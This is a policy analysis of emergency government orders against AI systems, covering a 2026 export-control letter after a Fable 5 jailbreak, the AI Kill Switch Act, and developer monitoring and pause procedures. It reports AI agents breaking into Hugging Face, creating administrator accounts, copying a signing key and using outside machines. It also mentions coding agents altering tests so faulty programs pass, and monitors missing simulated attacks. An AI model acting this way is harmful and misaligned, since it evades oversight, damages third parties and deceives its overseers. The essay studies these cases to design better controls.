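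The two sides disagree about what happened that afternoon. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told FOX Business that the company never refused to fix anything and had received no details of what to fix (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

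### What the letter required

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which BIS sends privately to tell one company that it needs a licence for something. The requirement applies at once, and BIS doesn't have to publish a draft or invite comments. According to Just Security, Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to chip and chip-equipment exporters, usually about particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public rules.

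*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the main instruction: "Until further notice, you must submit an application for an individually-validated license". Anthropic had to apply before exporting, re-exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but gave no reasons.

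Anthropic's public statement said the order covered any "foreign national", which is slightly too broad. The regulations' definition of a foreign person excludes lawful permanent residents as well as citizens, according to the Harvard Law Review. A German engineer with a green card could therefore have kept access under the order, if Anthropic had been able to identify her.

The letter cited two legal provisions. One, in the Export Control Reform Act, lets Commerce set "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security. The other, section 744.22(b) of the export regulations, lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence in certain countries will get an item. Critics noted that the second provision fits poorly with an order against foreigners everywhere.

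In a June letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, four members of Congress wrote that the law behind the "interim controls" requires an interagency process and public notice before Commerce identifies an emerging technology to control. They asked whether Commerce had followed that process and, if not, why it could skip it. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that the order had not gone through an interagency review and that none was required. According to S&P Global (2026), he explained that the State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications but do not have to approve "is informed" letters. That may be true of the letters in general, but it does not explain why Commerce could skip the process the members described.

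### How serious was the risk?

The administration's case rests on what the underlying model can do. Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, and Fable 5 is the same model behind a filter. If researchers could get past the filter within three days of release, hostile intelligence services might too. According to Rozenshtein, Sacks said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". An official told Axios that other companies' models did not raise the same concern because none exceeded the level Mythos had set.

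Anthropic replied that the jailbreak revealed nothing new. It consisted essentially of asking Fable 5 to read a particular codebase and fix any flaws. The model found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model Anthropic tested, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit.

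Anthropic showed the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, a security executive, who said that the researchers had asked the questions any defender would ask. She was one of more than 125 security specialists who signed an open letter against the order. *U.S. cybersecurity leaders to White House* (Nusca, 2026) quotes their complaint that the order had "taken the best models away from defenders".

Anthropic seems to have the better evidence about the jailbreak itself, because anyone can check the other models it tested. It is harder to know what else the technique might have unlocked, because a few days of testing by one team can show that a bypass exists but not how far it extends. A model with Mythos's abilities could also do much more than Haiku if someone got further past the filter. The government had some reason to worry on 12 June, but much less evidence that the danger was too urgent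 to allow a weekend of investigation.

Kessler denied that the decision was "based on a phone call" and said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the Commerce Department, assesses such risks. According to Anthropic, CAISI later tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

### Why everyone lost access

Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, and the order would have been less damaging if it had allowed for that. Lutnick could have given the company a week to sort its customers, let it rely on business customers' own statements about their staff, or promised not to penalise honest mistakes. Without any of these, each foreigner who got through was a possible violation, while shutting out an American broke no export rule, so the safest response was to shut out everybody.

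Officials may not have minded that Americans lost access too. According to the Anthropic source, they had asked that afternoon for the models to be taken down altogether, not just for foreigners to lose access. Export law lets Commerce control what foreigners receive, but does not give it a general power to take a product away from Americans. The department may therefore have written an order about nationality because it could use that power within hours. If so, the shutdown was broader than the letter's wording but no broader than officials wanted.

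### Release in two steps

Lutnick's second letter, sent on 26 June, removed the licence requirement for supplying Mythos 5 to "entities identified in Annex A" and their foreign employees. It also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the annex covers more than 100 American institutions, including companies and government agencies. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5, the version with more safeguards, stayed restricted.

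A third letter, on 30 June, lifted the requirement for both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick said he could reimpose the restrictions if the company failed to meet these commitments or circumstances changed.

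By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also refuses harmless coding requests more often. Mythos 5 was still limited to approved American institutions in July, according to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, although no licence requirement remained. Anthropic was widening access in consultation with the government, but an excluded organisation had no published criteria to meet and no order to challenge.

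### Narrower orders that Commerce could have written

A restriction on weights only would have left nearly all of Fable 5's users unaffected, but it would not have stopped the jailbreak, which can be used without access to the weights.

A restriction limited to listed countries would have matched the regulation that Lutnick cited, and Anthropic could have applied it that evening by blocking those countries' network addresses. But Anthropic already barred foreign adversaries from using its models, so the restriction would have added little. A Chinese intelligence officer could have evaded it by disguising his location, though he could also have evaded a nationality rule by using an American's account.

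An order against **named parties** works when officials know who they are worried about, as they did with the telecoms company. It can't stop an unknown criminal who reads about a jailbreak online. Naming parties to exempt would have been more useful. The administration had already approved 111 organisations for the earlier Mythos model, so Lutnick could have attached that list, or just the American organisations on it, to the first letter. The defenders on Annex A waited two weeks. Officials had reason to distrust the 50 organisations that Anthropic added later, but they could still have used the list they had approved.

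The order could also have restricted **one capability**. Fable 5 could already pass risky requests to Opus 4.8, including most questions about biology and chemistry. Lutnick could have offered to exempt Fable 5 if Anthropic temporarily passed every request to analyse code to Opus 4.8 as well. Programmers would have lost much of what they paid for, while people using the model for legal research or translation would have kept it. Officials would have had to rely on Anthropic's classifiers on the day they had learned of a way past them, but a filter that catches almost anything containing code would have been harder to evade than one that has to distinguish attackers from defenders. This therefore seems to have been the best of the four options for Fable 5. Mythos 5 had no such filter for its users, so a list of exempt organisations would have been simpler for that model.

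### Five instruments compared

| Instrument | Time to take effect | Who must agree | How it describes the target | How errors are corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's account ban | minutes | the provider | an account, or accounts that behave alike | appeal to the provider |
| "Is informed" letter | hours | Commerce | whatever items, recipients or uses officials write down | another letter |
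| Entity List entry | weeks or months to prepare, then at once | a majority of a committee from Commerce, State, Defense, Energy and sometimes Treasury | names and addresses | a request for removal, which needs a unanimous vote |
| Published rule | months or years to prepare, then sometimes within days | Commerce, usually after other agencies comment | definitions, thresholds and lists of countries | public comments and amendments |
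| Statute | often years | both houses of Congress and usually the president | general terms that an agency fills in | amendment, or a court ruling |

The faster instruments need fewer people to agree, so fewer people can spot a mistake before it takes effect. A State Department official might have asked on 12 June whether the order had to cover British and Japanese banks.

But a fast instrument can be precise. The letter that stopped Nvidia's H20 sales in 2025 was also quick, but it covered one company's exports to particular destinations, and Nvidia knew where it was sending its chips. An account ban is even faster, and a mistaken one usually harms a single customer. The June letter was different because it restricted people based on a fact about them that nobody had recorded.

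Officials' ability to reverse a mistake easily matters as much as their speed. Lutnick could undo his letter with another letter, which is one advantage of leaving the decision to a single department. An Entity List entry is harder to undo, because one agency can block a removal that all the others support.

### A rule that took years

BIS was much slower to restrict rented chips. It issued the remote-access rule about four years after the first chip controls and 18 months after warning suppliers about the practice. WilmerHale believes agencies were split over the rule. If so, that may explain part of the delay.

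The chip export rules gave companies a much more usable text than Anthropic received. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) could tell clients how much computing power triggers a licence, which countries the rules cover and how long existing data centres have to comply. Shipments already in transit could continue under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, and companies have 60 days to comment. Anthropic's customers could not plan this way because the June letter was confidential until Bloomberg published it four days later.

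Even with the extra time, BIS left several terms unclear, as lawyers have pointed out, including when ordinary connections between data centres make them "linked". Meanwhile, Chinese companies had four years to rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. The rule is also as clear as it is partly because a data-centre operator can count its chips and ask its largest customers where they are based, whereas Anthropic had to classify the users of a product it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people.

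### When is a broad order worth it?

A simple calculation with invented figures can show when acting broadly at once is better than waiting for a precise order. Suppose a broad order wrongly covers 100 million people. They can switch to a weaker model, so each day they lose only 10 cents' worth of use each, or $10 million in total. Without any order, the chance each day of an AI-assisted attack that causes $10 billion of damage is *p*. Officials would need five days to prepare an equally effective order that covers nobody wrongly.

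If officials issue the broad order immediately and replace it after five days, the people wrongly covered lose 5 × $10 million = $50 million. The order also prevents an expected loss of 5 × *p* × $10 billion. The two are equal when:

*p* = $50 million ÷ $50 billion = 0.1% per day

Above that break-even point, the broad order is better than waiting. The five days cancel out, so the point would be the same if the precise order took a month, as long as the broad order ended when the precise one was ready.

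Now suppose the broad order stays in force for 18 days, as the June order did. It costs $180 million, but it improves on waiting only for the first five days, because after that the precise order would also have stopped the attackers. The break-even chance rises to $180 million ÷ $50 billion, or 0.36% per day.

The dispute about weaker models matters here too. If attackers can do nearly as well with unrestricted models, the order might prevent only one attack in ten:

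| Broad order lasts | Attacks it prevents | Break-even chance of an attack per day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 days | all | 0.1% |
| 18 days | all | 0.36% |
| 5 days | 1 in 10 | 1% |
| 18 days | 1 in 10 | 3.6% |

At 3.6% per day, an attack would be more likely than not within 19 days. Someone who believed that rate would have to explain why an attack hadn't already happened with the other models.

The calculation leaves out some harms, such as flaws that defenders fail to fix because they have lost their best tool. It also assumes that officials know *p*, when they might be wrong by a factor of a hundred on the first afternoon. Officials have much more control over how many people an order covers and how long it lasts. Both are good places to look for improvements, because halving either would halve the break-even chance.

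### Can a fast order be made safer?

Automatic expiry would limit how long a mistake lasts. The Export Control Reform Act provision refers to "interim" controls, but HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* reports that the June requirement was to last until BIS replaced it. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own security, which could happen within weeks. So Lutnick could have set the requirement to expire after three or four weeks. Listings in 0Y521, BIS's holding category for newly controlled items, already lapse after a year unless BIS extends them.

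Officials may renew an expiring order out of habit. Requiring a second department to approve each renewal would help prevent this. A company may also wait for the order to expire instead of fixing the problem, so officials can offer to end the order early once the company has fixed it.

Stating the reasons for a restriction would help the company fix the right problem. Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. Publishing the details could have helped attackers, but a confidential annex would have been enough to inform Anthropic, the only party able to repair the model. The four members of Congress also asked who could restore access and what criteria they would use, and Lutnick could have answered both questions without revealing anything about the flaw.

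Drafting definitions in advance would get some of the slow work done before an emergency. Anthropic is developing a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores how much a jailbreak adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can find it. The Amazon technique would probably score low on what it adds to existing tools, because weaker models did the same work, but perhaps high on how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, since it apparently took little skilled prompting. An agreed scale would at least have made it clear that the two sides were arguing about different things.

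A developer has an incentive to score its own flaws as minor, so a body such as CAISI should do the scoring when a government order depends on the score. The government could also agree in advance on which essential users, such as hospitals and power companies, keep access during an emergency.

**Stepwise widening** means starting with a narrow restriction and extending it if the danger turns out to be greater. Commerce might have started by restricting code analysis on 12 June, extended the restriction to unverified accounts the next day, and shut down the whole model only if testers found a broader jailbreak. This works well for a hosted model, because the provider can tighten access within minutes, but poorly for weights, because a copy taken during the narrow stage can't be recovered. Officials would also need some confidence that the developer would cooperate at each step, which they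 say they lacked in June.

Quick licences would let harmless users back in while the order remains in force. The June letter told Anthropic to apply through BIS's ordinary online system. Commerce could impose the restriction alone, but licensing could also involve State, Defense and Energy and take up to 90 days. Individual licences would also have been useless for Fable 5's many customers. The Treasury's general licences are a better model because they exempt a whole class of transactions from sanctions without separate applications. Commerce could have issued one for, say, banks in allied countries, but someone would still have had to define the class.

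**Court review** had little effect in this case. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, the American software company that sued on 23 June, dropped its suit after access returned. Even a longer order would have been hard to challenge, because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS's actions from the main statute under which American courts review agencies. A plaintiff has to argue instead that BIS exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution.

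The government can also end a case by changing the rule. In *Defense Distributed et al v. United States Department of State et al* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Texas, 2023), a dispute about export controls on files for printing guns, the government argued that the claims were moot because the agency no longer regulated the files. American courts sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if it is likely to recur and is always over too quickly for a ruling. Lutnick's statement that he might reimpose the restrictions would have helped Legion argue for this exception, but Legion would still have needed to show that it was likely to be affected again. Congress could avoid the problem by giving the company and its customers a hearing before a judge within a few days, with secret evidence heard in private.

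## What should an emergency order against an AI system cover?

Anthropic could obey the June order within hours because it controlled access to both models. A system that is attacking other people's computers may be much harder to stop. It may be running as hundreds of copies, some on machines its developer doesn't own, using passwords that belong to companies the developer has never dealt with. An order to "shut down the model" would leave the developer to work out which copies, machines and accounts it covers.

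### What responders had to find in July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows that the company still didn't know on 16 July which model the agents were running on. OpenAI didn't find evidence that its own agents might be involved until 20 July, so for those four days officials would not have known where to send an order.

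In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders stopped six groups of programs the agents had started. They disabled 311 software repositories the agents had used to exchange messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Then they reinstalled compromised servers and began rebuilding the whole cluster.

By 23 July OpenAI's teams reported that they had shut down everything running on the unreleased models involved and locked the weights. Two days later the company stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July it shut down one more saved version from the same family, which had received little traffic. Although OpenAI controlled the servers and knew its own models, it took nine days to shut down this copy.

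The agents had also used two resources that belonged to other people. They kept credentials and files in a user's account at an outside storage service, and they relayed requests through a program that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform.

Hugging Face rebuilt its compromised servers, revoked the affected credentials and began replacing others as a precaution. It also had to analyse more than 17,000 logged events to reconstruct what the agents had touched. It first tried commercial hosted models, but their safety filters blocked requests full of real attack commands, so it ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own servers. An emergency order that cuts off everyone's access to the best models could slow the clean-up in the same way, unless it exempts incident responders.

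### An inventory of a running system

An order would have to cover seven kinds of resource:

| Resource | What the order has to name | Who can act | What is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running copies | the model and everything derived from it | the developer, or whoever hosts a copy | versions with little traffic |
| Stored weights | every saved version and backup | whoever stores them | copies in old research folders |
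| Servers | clusters and cloud accounts | the data-centre operator or cloud provider | accounts under other names |
| Credentials | passwords, API keys and signing keys | the service that issued them | keys that can create new logins |
| Connected tools | email, payments, code execution, web access | the developer or the outside service | tasks already scheduled |
| Customer deployments | products built on the model | the customer, or the developer by cutting off its API | services that fail without the model |
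| Machines used without consent | the machine or account, and what to remove | the owner, the hosting company, or police with a warrant | owners who don't know |

Deleting the logins in use may not be enough. OpenAI found that the agents had copied a signing key, which a service uses to confirm that a login is genuine. Anyone with such a key can create new logins until the service replaces it.

Investigators need a copy of the weights to find out what went wrong, but someone could steal or restart that copy. OpenAI moved the affected versions to restricted storage, removed the available copies from their original locations and began changing the encryption keys.

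An AI developer generally has no right to log in to a stranger's computer, even to remove its own system. The FBI had a similar problem in April 2021 with malicious software on hundreds of American computers running Microsoft Exchange, and it got a warrant to remove the software without asking the owners first. An American warrant wouldn't normally authorise the same removal on a server in Brazil.

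Officials can't fill in every row of the table on the first day. They could instead order the developer to stop every copy of a named model and its derivatives that it can reach, revoke the credentials it issued, and report daily on whatever else it finds. If they had the power, they could then send further orders to cloud providers and other companies as the list grew.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

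The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), introduced on 23 July by Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would create part of that power. After consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, the Department of Homeland Security could order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system. The company would carry out the order itself. Officials would get no direct access to its servers, according to Anadolu Agency.

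Covered companies would have to maintain the technical ability to do four things:

- stop the system from processing requests;
- end users' access;
- suspend an account, a user or a pattern of use that poses a risk;
- shut the system down.

An emergency order could require any of these, as long as the action is "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Rep. Ted Lieu's office, describes a graduated response from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill itself only lists the gentler measures, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving dependent services to an earlier version, among the things the department must consider when it writes its rules, along with the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. Officials could probably order the gentler measures too, but only the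 general duty of proportionality would lead them to try those first.

The department could issue an order only after finding that a "covered incident" has occurred outside structured testing. The bill lists four kinds:

1. sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down;
2. unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage;
3. concealment of the system's capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism;
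4. a "loss-of-control scenario", in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

The fourth kind is extremely broad. Developers regularly see coding agents alter a test to make a faulty program pass, which is arguably pursuing an unintended goal. Read literally, the bill would let officials issue an emergency order in response, though the order would have to be mild to be proportionate.

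Yet the power is also too narrow for some emergencies, because it applies only after an incident has happened. The bill probably wouldn't have authorised an order in June, when officials feared what someone might do with a jailbreak but none of the four events was publicly known to have occurred. Lieu's office nonetheless presents the bill as an answer to both the June order and the Hugging Face attack.

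The Hugging Face attack may fall outside the bill as well. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the attack began inside a test and involved a model OpenAI had not released. The department could answer that breaking into another company's live systems isn't structured testing, even if the attack began in a test. Congress could settle the point by exempting only events that stay inside the test environment.

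A rival bill, the FRONTIER Act, would allow earlier action. According to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026), it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk".

### After the order arrives

A company that receives an order under the Kill Switch Act would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, notify affected users where practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then verify the company's compliance and report to Congress. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

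The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The department would have five days to decide, and if it didn't respond by then, the request would count as refused. The company could also petition the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. This route to court is clearer than the one export law offers, but the bill gives it only to the company. A customer whose business depended on the model would need another ground to sue.

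Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, and other violations $2 million. The misuse figures from Anthropic's stock-market filing imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $120 million a day. A company of that size might lose more by withdrawing its main model than by paying the fine. The department could also ask the Attorney General to take the company to court, which is probably the stronger threat.

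### Which systems do the thresholds leave out?

The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at prevailing US cloud prices. It covers a company only if the company:

- operates such a system or a product that incorporates one;
- offers it to others through an API, a hosted service or something similar;
- earned at least $500 million from it, together with affiliates, in the previous calendar year.

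The department would have to update these definitions within 90 days of the bill becoming law and every year after that, so the figures are a starting point.

As computing gets cheaper, a threshold set in dollars exempts larger and larger training runs, unlike one set in operations. Suppose an H100 rents for $2 an hour and runs at 40% of its peak 16-bit speed. Then $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations, which is seven times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. At $4 an hour, it buys about 3.6 × 10²⁵. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so it would be above a $100 million threshold at $4 an hour but below it at $2.

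Efficient developers can also stay below it. DeepSeek said training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours, or $5.6 million at $2 an hour.

The revenue test causes more trouble in an emergency. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, so that model earned nothing in 2025. Whether the bill would have covered it at launch, when officials were most worried about it, depends on whether revenue from a company's earlier models counts toward the $500 million. The bill refers only to revenue "from such technology", which leaves this unclear. The same ambiguity affects models that a company uses only internally, which earn nothing themselves but might be covered through the company's other products.

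The thresholds leave out a start-up with a dangerous model and few customers, a group that runs published weights privately, and a cloud provider that only rents servers to either of them. So the bill could cover the first row of the inventory when a large developer runs the copies, but it would give officials no power over most of the outsiders in the other rows.

Rep. Ted Lieu seems to have had large developers in mind. In an interview reported in his office's *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year* (2026), he cited hacks by "advanced closed-weight models" to justify the bill's urgency. The owners of those models are also the best able to switch them off without a law. The bill would ensure that they keep that ability and give officials a way to require its use.

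### Critics and progress

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted in Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, thinks it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law immediately against a cyberattack. Four days passed in July before anyone identified the models, which supports his view. He also fears that companies would meet the legal minimum and stop competing on safety, that American developers would fall behind foreign ones the law can't reach, and that officials could abuse a power to shut down a communications technology. Congress considered an "internet kill switch" in 2010 and dropped it partly because of similar concerns about speech.

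The risk of abuse is the most serious of these objections, because the fourth trigger is broad and there is no expiry date. Congress could reduce this risk by narrowing the definition and limiting how long an order lasts. The objection about a legal minimum is weaker, because developers currently have no federal duty to maintain a shutdown capability.

The bill had 12 cosponsors by 19 October, two of them Republicans, according to PRIA's legislation-tracking page *AI Kill Switch Act*. In late November it was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu, whom House Democrats elected caucus chair that month, wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in January, because otherwise he will have to reintroduce it. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects the new Democratic majorities to press for rules on frontier models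 but considers the outcome uncertain under divided government.

### European and Chinese approaches

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The power has no revenue threshold, so it can apply to small companies that the American bill would not cover.

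It is poorly suited to an attack in progress, though. The Commission can require a provider to reduce a systemic risk only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern, and it may hold talks with the provider first. A recall can take a model off the market but can't retrieve weights that people have downloaded.

China's general emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, early warning, response and recovery. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines that apply these phases to generative AI, with four levels of severity. For the response phase, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* that developers suspend both public and internal access to a critically dangerous model, and that compute providers cut off the hardware a runaway system needs to spread. These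 measures would cover internal models and hosting companies, which the American bill largely leaves out. But they are proposals, and the researchers consider China's existing mechanisms underdeveloped.

Reporting deadlines also matter, because officials can't respond to an incident they haven't heard about. The Kill Switch Act would allow 15 days to report one. Zhang and colleagues note that California requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and that the EU's voluntary code of practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

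### What developers plan to do themselves

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research institute RAND, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommended that developers write and practise escalation procedures. Participants in the exercises described in RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* also wanted thresholds agreed in advance.

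OpenAI adopted such a procedure after the July attack. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), small classifiers check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more capable automated investigators. The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A dangerous run could therefore continue for about an hour after it is detected. The monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the runs it covers.

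This plan usefully makes pausing the default. Staff who are still unsure after half an hour have to pause the run, so it can't continue just because people disagree about the evidence.

Businesses that use agents can buy similar controls. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* describes a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft that lets an operator halt one request, session or agent, or a whole company account, and then blocks the credentials the agent needs.

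### Authority granted in advance

Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, distinguishes circuit-breakers from escalatory measures. A circuit-breaker trips automatically and is easy to reset, like a halt in stock trading after a sharp fall. Escalatory measures need a deliberate decision at each step, made by progressively more senior people, and stay in place until someone verifies that the danger is over. He recommends circuit-breakers mainly for accidents, such as agents that interact too fast for people to follow, and escalation for systems working against human control.

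That division is hard to apply on the first day, when responders may not know which model is involved. A better guide is how much harm a mistaken step would do. Suppose an agent might cause $100 million of damage in the next hour. Pausing it costs its owner $500, while shutting down the whole model for an hour costs its users $20 million in total. If either step would prevent the damage, the pause is worthwhile when the chance of a real attack exceeds 0.0005% ($500 ÷ $100 million), and the full shutdown is worthwhile when it exceeds 20%.

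An automated monitor can often supply the weak evidence that justifies a pause, so it makes sense to authorise pauses in advance. A wider shutdown needs better evidence, and people need time to gather it. For example, a law could set these limits:

| Step | Who could order it | When it would lapse without further approval |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent or account, or block one credential | an automated monitor or the engineer on duty | after an hour |
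| Turn off one tool or capability for all users | the developer's head of security, or a designated official | after a day |
| Withdraw a model from all users | a cabinet secretary, with a second department's agreement | after a week |
| Disconnect data centres or networks that serve many systems | the head of government | after a week, unless a court or legislature agrees |

The law should limit the total cost of pauses as well as each individual pause. If a monitor wrongly paused 100,000 agents a day at $500 each, the cost would be $50 million a day. Monitors also miss attacks, so people need the authority to order a pause even when no alarm has sounded. Axios reports that Anthropic's monitoring failed to catch 20 of 40 simulated attacks in any of ten trials, and caught only eight in all ten.

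Sometimes an order should start broad. Immediately after the July attack, OpenAI paused every frontier-model run in its research clusters that could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. It couldn't quickly tell which runs were safe, and the pause mostly delayed its own research. Pausing customers' access in the same way would have interrupted thousands of businesses. The level of approval an order needs should therefore depend more on how many outsiders lose a service than on how many machines stop.

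Any step authorised in advance should also be reversible, which allows suspending an account but rules out deleting a model's weights. Even a pause can do lasting harm if a hospital's system stops halfway through a task, so customers that provide essential services need a tested fallback, such as an earlier version of the model.

Lifting a restriction needs as much care as imposing it. Gruetzemacher warns that responders who restore power or network access before removing the threat will be back where they started. OpenAI shut down the low-traffic version on 29 July, six days after its teams had reported the whole family shut down, which suggests that an order should require a fresh search for remaining copies before anyone restores access.

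## When is it better to list who may have access?

A restriction can list either who is denied access or who is allowed it. The Entity List is a deny-list, because exporters can supply a company that isn't on it unless some other rule applies. The annex to Lutnick's letter of 26 June 2026 was an allow-list, because it exempted only the organisations it named from the licence requirement for Mythos 5.

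A deny-list lets in any party that nobody has identified, and if that party is dangerous, its victims suffer for the uncertainty. An allow-list keeps unidentified parties out, so the burden falls on the harmless ones, who lose access.

An allow-list also makes companies responsible for showing that they qualify. Under an allow-list of cloud companies, Megaspeed would have had to explain its ownership before it received any Nvidia chips, instead of leaving officials to investigate afterwards.

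Many restrictions combine a list of who is allowed with a list of who is banned. OpenAI allows access only from its list of supported countries, but most people in those countries can open an account unless OpenAI has banned them.

### From Glasswing to open applications

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced on 7 April that eleven named partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, would use Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in their own software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic chose the members, and *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) describes the programme as invite-only.

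On 2 June Anthropic selected about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries for Project Glasswing, whose first group had already found more than 10,000 serious flaws. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) explains that a successful attack on any member's code could be catastrophic, and that for most members a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. New members had to meet security requirements before they got access.

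Anthropic conceded that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would probably need such tools. It had selected about 200 organisations in eight weeks. At that pace, selecting 200,000 would take more than 150 years.

In October Anthropic opened an expanded application scheme, and Glasswing's members moved into its top tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers:

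| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Users per organisation | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | analysing malware, responding to attacks | organisations and individuals | no default limit | two days |
| Red Team Access | authorised test attacks | organisations | 75 | two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | authorised test attacks on systems such as power grids | organisations | 25 | none |

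Anthropic decides on the first two tiers and reviews Specialized Access applications with the US government. A security-testing firm can support a Red Team application with a single public credential, such as recent credit for discovering a catalogued software flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two certified testers, and a recent report, contract or client reference. A firm founded six months ago by two talented testers would be too new to qualify unless it already had a public credential.

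Rejected applicants can try again after seven days. Applicants for a higher tier who qualify for a lower tier get the lower tier while they wait.

OpenAI launched a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. It began with automated identity checks and later added tiers for people who gave more evidence that they were defenders, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. By April OpenAI was expanding it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, TestingCatalog reports.

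OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* lists identity, risk, intended use and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem" as the factors in an access decision. The last factor is vague and probably favours large security vendors over a hospital that only wants to protect itself. Buying a contract doesn't guarantee access to the most specialised model. Under OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber Participant Addendum*, an organisation's answers on the application form become part of its contract, so OpenAI has a contractual remedy if they are false.

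### The GPT-5.6 partner release

The US government had a much larger role in the release of GPT-5.6. On 26 June OpenAI gave the model to about 20 partners, whom the government had approved individually, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI releases its most powerful AI model to just 20 partners* (2026). Roytburg and Nolan's *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (2026) reports that OpenAI shared names and the government gave feedback. A source told Axios that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026).

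OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that such a process should not become "the long-term default", because it keeps the best tools from defenders and foreign partners, among others. CAISI ran further tests, and OpenAI released the model publicly on 9 July, ending the partner list after 13 days.

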